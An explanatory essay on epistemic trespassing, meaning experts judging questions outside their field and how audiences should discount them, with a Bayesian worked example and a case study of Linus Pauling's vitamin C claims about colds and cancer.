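# Experts who speak outside their field, and how far audiences discount them

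## What it means for an expert to speak outside their field

A cardiologist goes through a patient's heart medication with him and then tells him that house prices in the town will fall next year. The patient will probably take the pills. He may well ignore the forecast, even if he thinks she is honest and intelligent, because he doubts that years of treating hearts have taught her much about the housing market.

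The cardiologist is doing what philosophers call epistemic trespassing ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge). She is an expert in one field who confidently judges a question in another, where she lacks the evidence or skills to judge well. The patient is discounting, which means giving an expert's claim less weight because it lies outside her home field, the one in which she can answer reliably. Most people can check very few expert claims themselves, so knowing where a speaker's competence ends gives them an easy way to guard against many errors, though it is much less obvious how well this works.

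People have long worried about experts who speak outside their field. In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates questions Athenians known for their skill and finds that craftsmen, because they are good at their craft, think they are also wise about the most important matters. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger opened his 1944 book on biology by admitting that people expect a scientist not to write on a topic he has not mastered. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne mentions both in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018). His main modern example is the chemist Linus Pauling, winner of two Nobel Prizes, who recommended huge doses of vitamin C against colds and cancer.

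### Fields, experts and trespassers

Ballantyne defines a field by a set of questions. The set can be as broad as the questions of biochemistry or far narrower, and a field need not match any university department. The borders between fields can also be unclear. Researchers in biochemistry and molecular biology, for example, study some of the same questions with different tools. An expert can therefore speak outside her field while staying within her discipline. An economist who has spent her career on auctions may be well outside her field when a journalist asks about inflation, although the audience hears her described as an economist on either topic.

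Expertise requires both enough relevant evidence to answer a field's questions reliably or responsibly and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. It does not require diplomas, job titles or being right. Ballantyne counts Isaac Newton as an expert on the physics of his day, though many of Newton's views were mistaken, because he had enough of the evidence and knew how to weigh it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) had set a stricter test in *Experts*. Goldman's expert holds a substantial body of true beliefs in the domain, more than the vast majority of people do, and can apply them to new questions. By this test, someone who knows all the literature but is largely wrong on the main questions is an expert only in a weak sense.

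For most purposes, the two definitions pick out the same people. They disagree when a whole field is wrong about something big. Specialists whom an outsider successfully contradicted may never have been experts by Goldman's strong definition, but by Ballantyne's they were experts who made a mistake. Ballantyne's definition is more practical for judging cases because we can use it to identify the experts before we know who was right.

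An expert speaking outside their field can lack the other field's evidence, its skills, or both. For example, a statistician commenting on a new drug may interpret the latest trial's figures correctly but know nothing about the five earlier trials. A physician who has read all of the trials may lack the statistical skills to interpret the figures correctly.

Experts trespass when they give confident verdicts on questions outside their field. Ballantyne separates holding an opinion from investigating, and thinks it can be proper to look into questions beyond one's competence. A cardiologist who reads about the housing market, or asks an economist an awkward question, is not trespassing. Nor is a philosopher who says that if neuroscience establishes one thing then another follows, so long as she does not vouch for the neuroscience. Passing on what specialists think is also not trespassing as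 Levy (2024) defines it in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, because his trespasser relies on her own assessment rather than on testimony. An outsider can also gain the competence they lack. When scientists announced that free will is an illusion, the philosopher Al Mele learned enough of the science to judge what it meant for the debate, a response Ballantyne calls far from ordinary.

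Writers differ on whether "trespassing" covers people who are not experts in any relevant field. Ballantyne's paper sets them aside. Ballantyne and Dunning, in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*, a short piece for general readers, extend the word to non-experts who overrule specialists, and Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, apply it to anyone without expertise in a domain who gives an opinion based on their own reading of the evidence. The narrow sense, which covers only experts, is the useful one for a study of discounting, because only a real expert has authority to carry into another field. DiPaolo (2021), in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, argues that trespassing is wrong because it abuses this authority and neglects how vulnerable novices are, though philosophers dispute when, if ever, it is wrong. Pseudoexperts differ from trespassers because they claim expertise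 in the field they talk about. *Pseudoexpertise*, which tries to define them, notes that the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson makes no such claim when he remarks on philosophy.

### Questions that belong to several fields

Ballantyne calls a question hybridized when a reliable answer needs evidence or skills from two or more fields. His example is what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, which killed most of the dinosaurs. Palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all work on that question.

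Questions can also become hybridized over time. From the 1950s to the 1980s, philosophers approached free will by analysing concepts and testing principles against imagined cases. Neuroscientists and psychologists then contributed experiments on the unconscious precursors of choice. A philosopher who kept answering "Are we free?" in the old way was now addressing a question shared with other fields. A question may be hybridized even when only one field works on it, in which case nobody from the missing field is there to object.

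Ballantyne doubts that an expert who notices the problem can do much to avoid it by narrowing her question. A metaphysician could decline to say whether people are free and address only whether freedom is compatible with determinism, the view that earlier events and the laws of nature settle everything that happens. But experiments on people's intuitions also bear on the narrower question, as does the philosophy of science, which has its own debate about what laws of nature are. He concludes that trespassing is common among ordinary researchers, not just professors on television.

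So the question of whether an expert is speaking inside her field often has no yes-or-no answer. A geologist who explains the extinction is an expert on the rocks but not on the plankton. How much weight her conclusion deserves depends on how much of the question is about each.

### How much to discount

In an example from Goldman, a passer-by states a sophisticated mathematical proposition that the listener understands but has never considered. Whether the listener should accept it depends partly on whether the speaker is a mathematics professor he knows or a nine-year-old child, because the professor's assertions about mathematics are more likely to be true.

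The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a speaker's assertion supports a claim. It is the probability that she would assert the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that she would assert it if it were false. At a ratio of 1, her assertion carries no information. Above 1 it supports the claim, and below 1 it counts against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* describes a juror's position in similar terms, with the juror wanting to know the probability of a hypothesis given that, say, a DNA expert asserts a match. According to *The Influence of Validation Data* (2024), an expert's opinion in any form is just new information to the person deciding, who has to assign their own likelihood ratio to it.

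Suppose, for illustration, that a listener gives a claim a probability of 0.20 before anyone speaks, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. An expert speaking in her own field asserts 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones, a ratio of 8. By Bayes's theorem, the listener should multiply the odds by this ratio if she asserts the claim, which gives odds of 2 to 1, a probability of about 0.67. Outside her field, the same expert asserts 50% of true claims and 40% of false ones, a ratio of 1.25. Her assertion then raises the odds to 0.3125, a probability of about 0.24. The table adds a more reliable outsider for comparison.

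| Speaker | Asserts, if true | Asserts, if false | Likelihood ratio | Probability after hearing her (from 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert in her home field | 80% | 10% | 8 | 0.67 |
| Same expert outside it | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 0.24 |
| A more reliable outsider | 60% | 15% | 4 | 0.50 |

Suppose that of 1,000 such claims, 200 are true and 800 are false. Within her field, the expert asserts 160 of the true claims and 80 of the false ones, so two in three of her assertions are true. Outside it, she asserts 100 of the true claims and 320 of the false ones, so fewer than one in four of her assertions are true.

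A listener who misses the difference applies the ratio of 8 everywhere and assigns a probability of 0.67 to a claim that deserves 0.24. This is under-discounting. The opposite mistake, over-discounting, is to dismiss the more reliable outsider because she has the wrong degree. The listener then stays at 0.20 when he should be at 0.50, and an audience that does this loses the benefit of an outsider who has noticed something.

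Most of the damage in the example comes from the false claims. If the expert recognized fewer truths outside her field (50% instead of 80%) but stayed as careful about falsehoods, her ratio would still be 5. If she recognized as many truths but became less careful about falsehoods (40% instead of 10%), it would be 2. So a listener most needs to know how readily an outsider makes false claims, and he can learn little about that from a confident manner.

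Discounting is also different from disbelief. If a much stranger claim has a starting probability of 0.02, even the home-field expert, with her ratio of 8, raises it only to about 0.14. A listener can therefore give her word full weight and still doubt the claim, because he thought it so unlikely to begin with. To show that an audience discounts a speaker, researchers have to keep the claim the same and change who makes it.

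### Four conditions

Audiences don't calculate likelihood ratios when they listen to an expert. If they still discount claims from outside the expert's field by roughly the right amount, something about the situation must be helping them. Four conditions look necessary, but these are hypotheses. Actual cases may show that audiences can do without one of them, or that all four together are not enough.

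1. The audience can see where the expert's field ends.
2. The expert's reliability really drops there.
3. Field specialists, the people who are expert in the field the outsider has entered, answer in public.
4. The audience has no strong wish to believe the claim.

Philosophers disagree about whether audiences can tell when an expert has left their field. Ballantyne thinks flagrant cases are easy to recognize. *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, an essay on the blog Noahpinion, questions who gets to decide, and whether the biologist Richard Dawkins, another of Ballantyne's examples, was trespassing when he wrote about religion. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) argues that judges, litigators and jurors can often spot a trespasser from credentials and track record. Levy holds that they need expertise to do this, because they must judge where domains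 end and whether skills carry over between them. His argument is strongest for the long-running disputes he made it for, in which both sides have impressive credentials, and weaker for a patient listening to a heart doctor talk about house prices. Trespassing is probably easy to see when the two fields have different names and hard to see inside a discipline or on a hybridized question, which is where Ballantyne expects much of it to happen.

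Levy takes trespassers to be typically far less reliable than domain experts, but allows for exceptions, such as when the field itself is corrupt. Ballantyne and Dunning describe a more gradual drop, in which experts' skills are less likely to transfer the further they move from their own field. If that is right, applying the same discount to all outsiders will be too harsh on those from nearby fields, too lenient on those from distant ones, or both. Where reliability does not drop at all, audiences that notice when experts leave their field will be worse off, since they will discount claims that deserved full weight.

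Specialists can answer publicly to correct a listener who didn't notice that an expert was speaking outside their field. Suppose the listener who discounted too little, and now gives the claim a probability of 0.67, hears a specialist reject it. If she rejects 80% of false claims and 10% of true ones, her rejection divides the odds by 8, from 2 to 0.25, and returns the listener to his starting probability of 0.20. This calculation assumes that she reached her view independently of the outsider. Additional opinions help only if they are also somewhat independent. Goldman shows that a second expert adds no evidence if he would echo the first equally often whether the first was right or wrong, and this applies to specialists who agree with each other as much as to an outsider's admirers. Refuting outsiders also takes time that specialists may prefer to spend on their own work.

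The listener must also accept the specialist's ratio of 8, and some will not. Ballantyne and Dunning report a survey from Dunning's laboratory in which many respondents thought scientists were neither trustworthy nor competent enough to judge on vaccines, climate change, genetically modified organisms and nuclear power. This distrust was concentrated among people who lacked basic knowledge of the scientific method. It was also correlated with the belief that scientists are free to say whatever they like, though the survey doesn't show that either factor causes the distrust. For someone with that belief, a specialist's rebuttal has a ratio near 1 and barely changes their view.

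The audience's own wishes are the hardest factor to include in this calculation. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between rival experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals and credentials, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. The novice's own interests are not on the list, but they can distort his use of every item on it. A listener who wants a claim to be true can start with a high prior, assign the outsider's testimony a high likelihood ratio, and give too little weight to the specialists who object, and each step will feel to him like ordinary judgment. Levy observes that both sides in a lasting dispute check credentials and funding, and that each extends trust from the people and institutions it already trusted. These wishes need not be political. A patient saving for a deposit may find the cardiologist's forecast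 of falling house prices more convincing than a patient about to sell would.

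## When judging outside one's field is a mistake

If a patient is right to give his cardiologist's housing forecast little weight, then presumably she should too, since she knows better than he does how little she has read about housing. Ballantyne's case against trespassing rests on roughly this idea. The philosophers who have answered him mostly agree that something is wrong with trespassing, but disagree about what it is and how many of the experts who cross into another field are at fault.

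### The reason to lower confidence

A philosopher might conclude that people lack free will, then learn that neuroscientists and psychologists have relevant evidence that she hasn't read and couldn't assess if she did. Ballantyne thinks she should recognise that her question needs resources from a field in which she is at best a novice. She formed her view without some of what a reliable answer requires, so on his account she formed it neither reliably nor responsibly. This gives her reason to be less confident, unless she can find what he calls a defence, a reason to think that she broke no rule of good judgment.

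This reasoning doesn't bear on whether people are free, and the neuroscience might still support her. She has learned something about how she formed her opinion. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence.

One objection is that nobody consults every source. Ballantyne considers a mechanic who knows two fairly reliable tests for an engine fault, one taking five minutes and the other several hours. If the quick test finds nothing, the mechanic can sensibly skip the long one, and an expert might treat her own field as the quick test. Ballantyne answers that the mechanic knows the quick test is good enough, whereas an expert who knows that a question is hybridized has reason to doubt that her own field is enough.

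I think this answer is fair, but it depends heavily on whether the expert recognizes the question as hybridized, and experts dispute that. When critics complained that the philosopher Colin McGinn had written a book on disgust without knowing the earlier research, he replied that the book's main question belonged to philosophy alone. An expert who believes this about her own question will not be moved by Ballantyne's argument, even if her belief is wrong.

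Ballantyne also leaves open how far confidence should fall. An expert who goes from 95% to 93% sure has lowered her confidence, but Ballantyne clearly wants more than that. He thinks trespassers should usually either acquire the missing expertise or stop giving confident answers to hybridized questions. Whether an outsider should stop being confident, rather than just become less so, depends on how much the missing evidence matters, and she is badly placed to estimate that.

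### Three defences

A trespasser is sometimes right that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. Ballantyne dismisses astrologers' claims, though he admits they have evidence and skills he lacks, because he doesn't think these add up to a reliable method. But an outsider needs good grounds for dismissing a field. She can ask people who know both fields, or study the second until she is competent to judge it, in which case she is no longer trespassing. She might also argue that the evidence she hasn't read could only help her case, but in interdisciplinary debates the evidence usually points in several directions. Ballantyne mainly worries that researchers dismiss other people's work too easily. Many philosophers have told him that the Gettier problem, a puzzle about how to define knowledge that is central to his specialty, was a waste of time.

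A bolder defence is that evidence from the trespasser's own field settles the question. Ballantyne replies that someone who thinks she has decisive evidence needs to explain why the debate continues, and the best explanation is usually that her evidence is weaker than she believes. I think this defence succeeds slightly more often than he allows. An outsider needs no training in pharmacology to be sure that the columns in a published table don't add up, though she may need it to know whether the mistake affects the paper's conclusion.

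Ballantyne expects trespassers to defend themselves most often by saying that their skills transfer to the new field. A good scientist, for example, might say that she can assess arguments about God because she can assess arguments in general. Ballantyne draws on the psychology of learning to see when this defence is plausible.

In an experiment first run in 1908 and repeated in 1941, boys shot at an underwater target, which appeared displaced because light bends at the water's surface. The experimenters explained refraction to some of the boys beforehand. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, those boys needed fewer shots to hit it than the others did. So knowledge can transfer, at least to a new task that closely resembles the old one.

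Skill often fails to transfer when a new problem bears less resemblance to familiar ones, or when the resemblance is harder to see. Children in Brazil who did sums correctly while selling corn and peanuts in the street could not solve similar problems on paper at school. People who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve one about warfare that had the same structure. Skills can also transfer when they shouldn't. When experimenters told middle-school pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three quarters gave a number.

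Most of these subjects were children or people solving puzzles, so they are an imperfect guide to how a physicist fares in philosophy. The psychologist Samuel Wineburg asked professional historians and high-school seniors to explain events at the Battle of Lexington, in the American Revolution, from fragmentary and conflicting documents. Specialists in American history did best, but historians of other subjects still did better than the students. This suggests that experts who move to a nearby field keep only part of their advantage.

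Ballantyne can accept this, because he asks what a trespasser has reason to believe about her own skills, and her skills might transfer without her having good reason to think so. She has no track record in the new field. He compares her to a classical pianist who hasn't studied jazz but claims he can play like Oscar Peterson. Nobody should believe the pianist until he plays. She also lacks background knowledge, and general advice such as "consider alternative explanations" is little help to someone who doesn't know the alternatives. Even if her skills transfer, she still lacks the other field's evidence.

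### Checking with a colleague

Ballantyne suspects that people have to trespass into other fields to answer most important questions, and suggests that perhaps they should never do it alone. If an outsider takes her answer to a colleague from the other field, who tests it and thinks it sounds right, her view becomes more reasonable, even though she still knows little about the field. Ballantyne calls this an easement, after the legal right to cross someone else's land.

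An easement's value depends on the colleague. Ballantyne notes that an outsider may be unable to tell whether her colleague represents the field well, or what to do if other qualified people disagree with him. Colleagues can also be too polite. In *Epistemic neighbors*, Watson (2022) writes that as a hospital ethics consultant, he sometimes has to ask for a second physician to review a patient's plan of care independently. Too often, he reports, the second physician approves the plan because he trusts the first. Such an approval is close to the echo that Goldman says adds no evidence.

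### What the expert owes her listeners

Ballantyne predicts that many trespassers will never notice that they are trespassing. He cites the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning, who argued in 1999 that people who know little about a subject tend not to realize it, because recognizing a correct answer takes much the same knowledge as producing one. This is a problem for Ballantyne's own account, because his reason to lower confidence applies only to experts who realize that they are outside their field, and not to oblivious trespassers, who are presumably more dangerous.

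DiPaolo thinks trespassing is wrong because trespassers abuse their authority over people who depend on it. He thinks any explanation must cover people who never acknowledge trespassing and must depend on the trespasser's being an expert, and his meets both requirements. Missing evidence can't be the whole explanation, because a bus driver with strong views on interest rates lacks the economist's evidence just as a famous physicist does, yet people worry much more about the physicist.

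Watson agrees with him that lost justification doesn't explain enough, and gives the familiar example of an uncle, perhaps an engineer or a physician, who holds forth about politics. His relatives ignore him without alarm because he isn't using his professional standing to persuade them, and it probably wouldn't work if he tried.

I don't think DiPaolo's account can replace Ballantyne's. If the cardiologist sells her house without telling anyone her forecast, she abuses no one's trust, but the forecast is just as badly founded. Ballantyne explains why she shouldn't believe it, while DiPaolo's account shows why announcing it to her patients would be worse. The damage that concerns DiPaolo also depends on how listeners respond, since a trespasser whom everyone discounts correctly will mislead very few people.

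The philosopher Mikkel Gerken has asked what experts owe an audience when they speak outside their field. They could at least say that they are doing so, which takes little effort and gives listeners the information they need to discount what they hear. One of the 47 climate scientists interviewed for *Advocacy* was troubled by people who move between subjects without declaring where their expertise lies, and thought this damages their credibility even on the subjects they do know.

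But the interviewees found it hard to say where expertise ends. Some suggested that a scientist's training might let her speak about neighbouring fields with much more expertise than a layperson, though less than a specialist. If so, she would mislead people by saying "I'm not an expert on this", but also by giving no disclaimer. In court, a disclaimer may not be enough. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* argues that an expert witness who says she is not speaking as an expert is still trespassing if she then gives the opinion.

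### Neighbours

As Gerken points out, scientists who work together constantly cross into each other's fields, and apologizing each time would be tiresome. Watson thinks Ballantyne is wrong to treat every crossing as suspect until someone justifies it. He compares this to a rancher in a Western who meets a stranger with a gun. Watson thinks many experts are more like neighboring farmers, who know each other's business well enough to come and go on each other's land.

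Watson argues that competence comes in degrees and that fields overlap. An estate agent who has watched hundreds of sales knows less about mortgages than a lender does, but if she says the documents contain an error, the lender should look. A hospital's lawyer can speak with authority about the criteria for brain death, because they appear in hospital policies that lawyers help to draft, but she would be trespassing if she gave an opinion on ventilator settings. Watson concludes that an expert's authority in another field extends as far as the overlap does.

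Watson's most detailed case is about a hematologist, a specialist in blood, who is in charge of a patient's care and consults an oncologist. The oncologist recommends a bone marrow transplant. The hematologist rejects the recommendation because she knows that a transplant requires good nutrition, and that this patient either has a condition that stops him absorbing food or can't reliably get enough of it. Watson says that she has crossed into oncology and was right to, and that she needed none of the three defences that Ballantyne rejects.

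Ballantyne could reply that she hasn't trespassed by his definition either. She has the evidence about this patient and the skill to interpret it, and she isn't disputing what transplants do to cancer. Levy makes a similar point about Watson and Gerken. He says they find much trespassing harmless because they count any crossing as trespassing, whereas he reserves the word for experts who settle a question outside their competence on their own reading of the evidence. I don't think this describes Watson accurately, since Watson carefully distinguishes crossing from trespassing, but Levy is right that much of the disagreement is about words.

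The remaining disagreement is about the starting presumption, and the setting matters more to that than either metaphor. Hospital specialists share much of their training, see the same patient and can correct each other the same afternoon, so it makes sense for them to begin by taking each other seriously. Those conditions are absent when an astrophysicist answers a television interviewer's question about philosophy.

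Watson also cites studies in which team-based medicine cut errors by about 20% and deaths by 15% to 50%, depending on the type of unit. These figures support teamwork in general, but his argument depends on the benefit of specialists overruling one another. Several of the studies evaluated teamwork training, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from specialists doing this.

### Agreeing with specialists and contradicting them

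Watson's other medical case is a family physician who tells patients that vaccines don't cause autism. She isn't a virologist or an epidemiologist, and Watson grants that reading the published studies alone wouldn't let her speak as an expert on vaccine safety. He still thinks she can speak with authority, because she understands enough medicine to follow the research and to know which specialists to trust, and nearly all of them agree.

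I think the last part matters most. A second family physician might have the same training and have read the same papers, but tell her patients that the specialists are wrong. Watson would surely not say she has the same authority as the first. The first physician is mostly passing on what specialists have concluded, which isn't trespassing on Levy's definition, while the second is relying on her own assessment against theirs. An expert in a neighbouring field may know enough to relay a field's conclusions but not nearly enough to overturn them.

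On Levy and Varley's account, the second physician doesn't know how to defer, or to whom. They think outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognized, so that part of the defence is easier to satisfy than Ballantyne suggests. But they think outsiders must also know how to defer, which means taking the field's opinions and the shape of its debates very seriously and being suitably cautious about dissent. It doesn't require agreement. People learn to defer in this way through long experience in a field, which outsiders almost always lack.

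Suppose a statistician reanalyses a drug trial and finds that the drug works unusually well in women over sixty. Her calculation is correct and she has read the relevant papers. But a specialist might know that similar effects have appeared in the field several times and disappeared in every follow-up, or that nobody trusts the questionnaire the trial used. Little of this may be in print, and without it she will be too confident in her result.

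The drawback of this requirement is that an outsider who meets it is almost an insider. Specialists learn from experience which ideas their colleagues have stopped taking seriously, and occasionally the colleagues were wrong to stop. An outsider who has absorbed the field's sense of what is worth considering will be less likely to make a foolish claim, but perhaps also less likely to revive a good idea that the field has dropped.

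### Who decides where a field ends

All of these accounts assume that somebody can say who the specialists are. The blogger Noah Smith doubts this in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*. When philosophers of religion complain that Richard Dawkins is on their territory, Smith asks how it became theirs. They have thought about religion, discussed it with each other and cited each other's papers. Clergy might claim as much access to questions about the divine, and sociologists have better methods for studying religion's effects on society. Several readers told him that many religious studies scholars regard the philosophers of religion as trespassers.

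This objection works well against the example but less well against Ballantyne's definition, which ties expertise to evidence and skill and would count sociologists as experts wherever they have both. Smith also reads Ballantyne as telling people to stay within their own fields, although Ballantyne encourages outsiders to investigate and collaborate. The difficulty returns when the definition is applied, because someone has to judge which evidence and skills a question requires, and the people usually asked are those already working on it. Ballantyne suggests that outsiders who suspect a field is intellectually bankrupt find out what its apparent experts think, which is sensible advice for most fields but poor advice for astrology.

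Outsiders can sometimes judge a field's experts by results they can check. Watson borrows an example from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who can't assess particle physics but can see that nuclear reactors run. That gives him reason to trust nuclear engineers, who in turn rely on particle physicists. Philosophy of religion produces no such results, which may be why the argument over whose field it is is so hard to settle.

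A field would certainly lose something by keeping outsiders out. Watson cites the journalist David Epstein's account of InnoCentive, a company started by the drug maker Eli Lilly, which posted online 21 problems that Lilly's chemists had failed to solve. Outsiders solved just over a third of them, and one of the solvers was a lawyer who specialized in chemical patents. He submitted a proposal and people with the relevant expertise checked it, so nobody had to take his word for it. A field can get much of the benefit of outsiders this way without treating their confident verdicts as authoritative, provided its members are willing to look at what outsiders send them. If they aren't, an outsider with a good idea has little choice but to appeal to the public, who will have trouble telling her from a crank.

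### Are laypeople trespassing too?

Watson wants laypeople to consult a "council of trust", a group of experts from different but neighbouring fields who are free to disagree with one another. In 1998 the gastroenterologist Andrew Wakefield published a fraudulent paper linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. A worried parent in 1999 could have asked a medical researcher, who would have said that a single study proves little, and an immunologist, who would have pointed out that Wakefield was not an immunologist. Their advice would have been useful, but it wouldn't have revealed the fraud, which a specialist could also have committed. Watson admits that people tend to choose advisers who share their biases, and that a council is of limited help when a problem is so new that even specialists are unsure.

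Philosophers since Goldman have given laypeople a checklist for choosing between experts who disagree. Levy argues that only experts can use it properly.

- **Arguments.** A practised debater will sound convincing to a layperson whether or not he is right, and may well outperform a real specialist.
- **Agreement.** A consensus is good evidence only if the specialists are independent enough of each other. Scientists have to rely on one another to do their work at all, and it takes knowledge of the particular field to see when they do so too much.
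- **Track record.** If new brake pads work, the mechanic knew how to fit them. That doesn't show that the car needed them.
- **Interests.** Each side accuses the other of following the money, and many scientists do depend on grants for some or all of their salary.
- **Credentials.** In lasting disputes both sides have them. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, sided with the industry-funded campaign to cast doubt on climate science.

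So a layperson who works through the list is using her own judgment to settle a question in a field she doesn't understand. Trespassing experts are unreliable because they do the same, and she has less to base her judgment on than they have. Levy grants that she does less harm, since her status is unlikely to sway anyone, but he thinks her conclusion is at least as unreliable.

Levy accepts that an expert's lack of competence in a domain is a reason to discount what she says there. But he also thinks laypeople can't reliably tell when experts are speaking outside their competence. Discounting by field therefore seems to be a sound rule that laypeople can't reliably apply.

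Levy's best example is William Happer, a physicist who denies that humans are causing climate change. Another philosopher had classed Happer as a trespasser and wondered how a novice could be expected to know that. Levy replies that Happer is harder to classify, because climate science includes a lot of physics, so knowing that he is a physicist isn't enough to tell whether he is outside his field.

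A listener who can't tell whether an expert is speaking inside her field can still discount her somewhat. The expert in the earlier table multiplies the odds of a claim by 8 when she asserts it inside her field and by 1.25 when she asserts it outside. If the listener thinks the two cases are equally likely, he should expect her to assert 65% of true claims and 25% of false ones. Her assertion then has a likelihood ratio of 2.6, which raises the probability of a claim from 0.20 to about 0.39. He would reach 0.67 if he knew she was inside her field and 0.24 if he knew she was outside it.

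Levy could object that "equally likely" is another guess by someone unqualified to make it. If laypeople could guess no better than chance whether an expert is speaking within her field, discounting by field would be useless, and they would do just as well to discount everybody by the same moderate amount. But Levy hasn't shown that their guesses are that bad. He draws his examples from disputes that have lasted, and he himself remarks that when a criterion is useful, people have usually already used it. His examples would therefore leave out the disputes that people settled quickly by checking someone's profession.

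His account of how people really use the checklist also allows for discounting. He thinks they extend trust they already have. A patient who trusts medical schools and licensing bodies will trust the cardiologist they certify, and can see that they certified her in cardiology. The patient can rely on their judgment of where her competence lies instead of his own. This is only as reliable as the institutions he trusts, so someone who trusts bad sources will discount the wrong people, even if he is just as careful.

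Simpson and Handfield (2025) object that Levy's wider view of expertise implies it is rational to defer to apparent authorities without question. Such deference would rule out any discounting, since the cardiologist is an apparent authority too. In *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism*, Levy (2025) replies that they have badly misread him and that he doesn't require uncritical deference.

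He does want better signals of who is reliable. When towns grew too large for buyers to know sellers personally, trade associations and government regulation partly replaced reputation, and he thinks expert advice now needs something similar. Medical licensing already provides a fairly good signal for the cardiologist. It would be much harder to design a certificate that told the public how far to trust a physicist talking about the climate.

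## Linus Pauling on vitamin C, and other Nobel laureates

The limits of the chemist Linus Pauling's expertise are also hard to define. He won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1954 and the Peace Prize for 1962, and according to Oregon State University's *Biographical Note* he is still the only person with two unshared Nobel Prizes. His work on the structure of molecules took him far into biology. He discovered the basic structures of proteins, and in a 1949 paper he and his colleagues showed that hemoglobin from people with sickle cell anemia has a different electric charge from that of healthy people. Hemilä (2012), in *Linus Pauling, vitamin C, and the common cold*, credits that paper with laying the groundwork for molecular medicine.

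When Pauling began to recommend vitamin C, people heard a chemist who had already helped to explain a disease talking about a chemical. But he had no similar record in testing treatments on patients, the skill he needed to support his new claims. The boundary between chemistry and clinical research is much harder for a layperson to see than the one between cardiology and house prices.

### The common cold

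In an interview in *Linus Pauling in His Own Words* (1995), Pauling described how he came to write *Vitamin C and the Common Cold* (1970). In a short talk at the opening of a New York medical school, he said that vitamin C helps prevent colds. Victor Herbert, a professor in the audience, wrote to ask for a single double-blind study that supported this, one in which neither the subjects nor the people handing out the pills know which pills are real. Pauling answered that he couldn't name one and hadn't looked at the literature. Some months later he found six studies that he thought all favoured the vitamin. Herbert remained unimpressed, and after several more letters Pauling was irritated enough to write the book, which took him two months.

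Pauling had made the claim before checking it, but he then checked it seriously. In 1971 he published what Hemilä calls one of the first meta-analyses in medicine, combining the results of four placebo-controlled trials. He calculated that if vitamin C did nothing, a reduction in illness as large as the trials found would occur by chance about twice in 100,000 tries.

Pauling then estimated the size of the benefit mainly from one trial, published by Ritzel in 1961, of 279 schoolchildren at a skiing camp in the Swiss Alps. The 139 who took a gram of vitamin C a day had 17 colds, while the 140 who took a placebo had 31, and the vitamin group had 61% fewer days of illness per child. It was a good trial, randomized and double-blind. Hemilä counts it among six trials in people under heavy physical strain or in severe cold, all of which found fewer colds with vitamin C. Pauling's mistake was to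 apply Ritzel's figures to the general population, most of whom don't live under such conditions.

Pauling applied his mathematics to medicine without much trouble, but he lacked a feeling for how much results vary between groups of patients. Hemilä thinks Pauling could not imagine how widely the later trials would differ.

Those trials happened largely because of the book. Before it, only one trial had given people a gram or more of vitamin C a day throughout, and about 20 more appeared within a decade of its publication. Anderson (1977), who helped to run a large trial at the University of Toronto in the winter of 1972–73, saw a dilemma for outsiders because only insiders have the skills and facilities to test an idea. He suggested that perhaps an outsider should write a popular book on a popular subject and provoke some insiders into trying to disprove it, which was how his own group had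 become involved.

In 1975 researchers at the US National Institutes of Health concluded from a trial that the apparent benefits were a placebo effect, and two negative reviews came out the same year. Textbooks then taught that vitamin C was useless against colds. Hemilä, who has published on the question since the early 1990s, thinks the textbooks were too negative. From the trials up to 2007, he concludes that vitamin C affects how long colds last and how severe they are, and probably prevents some colds under special conditions. He thinks Pauling was right that there was an effect but "greatly over-optimistic" about it.

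### Cancer

Pauling's claims about cancer fared worse. He made them with Ewan Cameron, a surgeon at the Vale of Leven hospital in Scotland. Their main paper, *Supplemental Ascorbate in the Supportive Treatment of Cancer* (1976), compared 100 terminal patients who had taken vitamin C with 1,000 who had not. The usual dose was 10 grams a day, given intravenously for about ten days and then by mouth. They reported average survival of 204 days with the vitamin and 50 days without it.

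The researchers had not assigned patients to the two groups at random. The controls came from the hospital's records for the previous ten years, ten for each treated patient, matched for sex, age and type of cancer. A doctor, Frances Meuli, picked them without knowing how long the treated patients had lived, a sensible precaution against favouritism.

It couldn't correct a problem with the starting dates. For the treated patients, Cameron and Pauling counted survival from when at least two doctors agreed that conventional treatment could do no more. For the controls, Meuli had to find a similar date in old files, sometimes that of the operation at which surgeons found they couldn't remove the tumour, and sometimes that of the patient's last admission for "terminal care". A last admission is bound to be close to death, because a patient who recovered enough to go home and come back would have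 had a later one. *The Vitamin C Cancer Study That Started It All*, on a popular nutrition website, adds that a fifth of the controls died within days of being declared terminal, while none of the treated patients did. The treated patients were probably less ill to begin with, since a vitamin is unlikely to have prevented all the deaths in the first few days.

Cameron and Pauling (1978) reported a second comparison in *Supplemental ascorbate in the supportive treatment of cancer*, again with 100 patients and 1,000 controls, some of them the same people as before. This comparison lacked even Meuli's precaution. Cameron recalls in *Vitamin C and Cancer* that he and a research assistant chose the controls themselves. He also says he never ran a randomized trial because a lone surgeon in a fairly small hospital would have needed a decade or more to find enough similar patients.

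Pauling knew that the claim needed a better test. According to a 1979 press release from the Linus Pauling Institute, *Linus Pauling Rebuts New Mayo Study on Vitamin C*, he asked the National Cancer Institute in 1973 for a randomized double-blind trial, and its officials refused for several years. Charles Moertel of the Mayo Clinic eventually agreed to run one.

Moertel's team randomly assigned 150 patients with advanced cancer to 10 grams of vitamin C a day or a placebo. *Failure of high-dose vitamin C therapy to benefit patients*, the 1979 report, covers the 60 patients on the vitamin and 63 on the placebo whom the team could evaluate. Median survival was about seven weeks, and the two groups' survival curves essentially overlapped.

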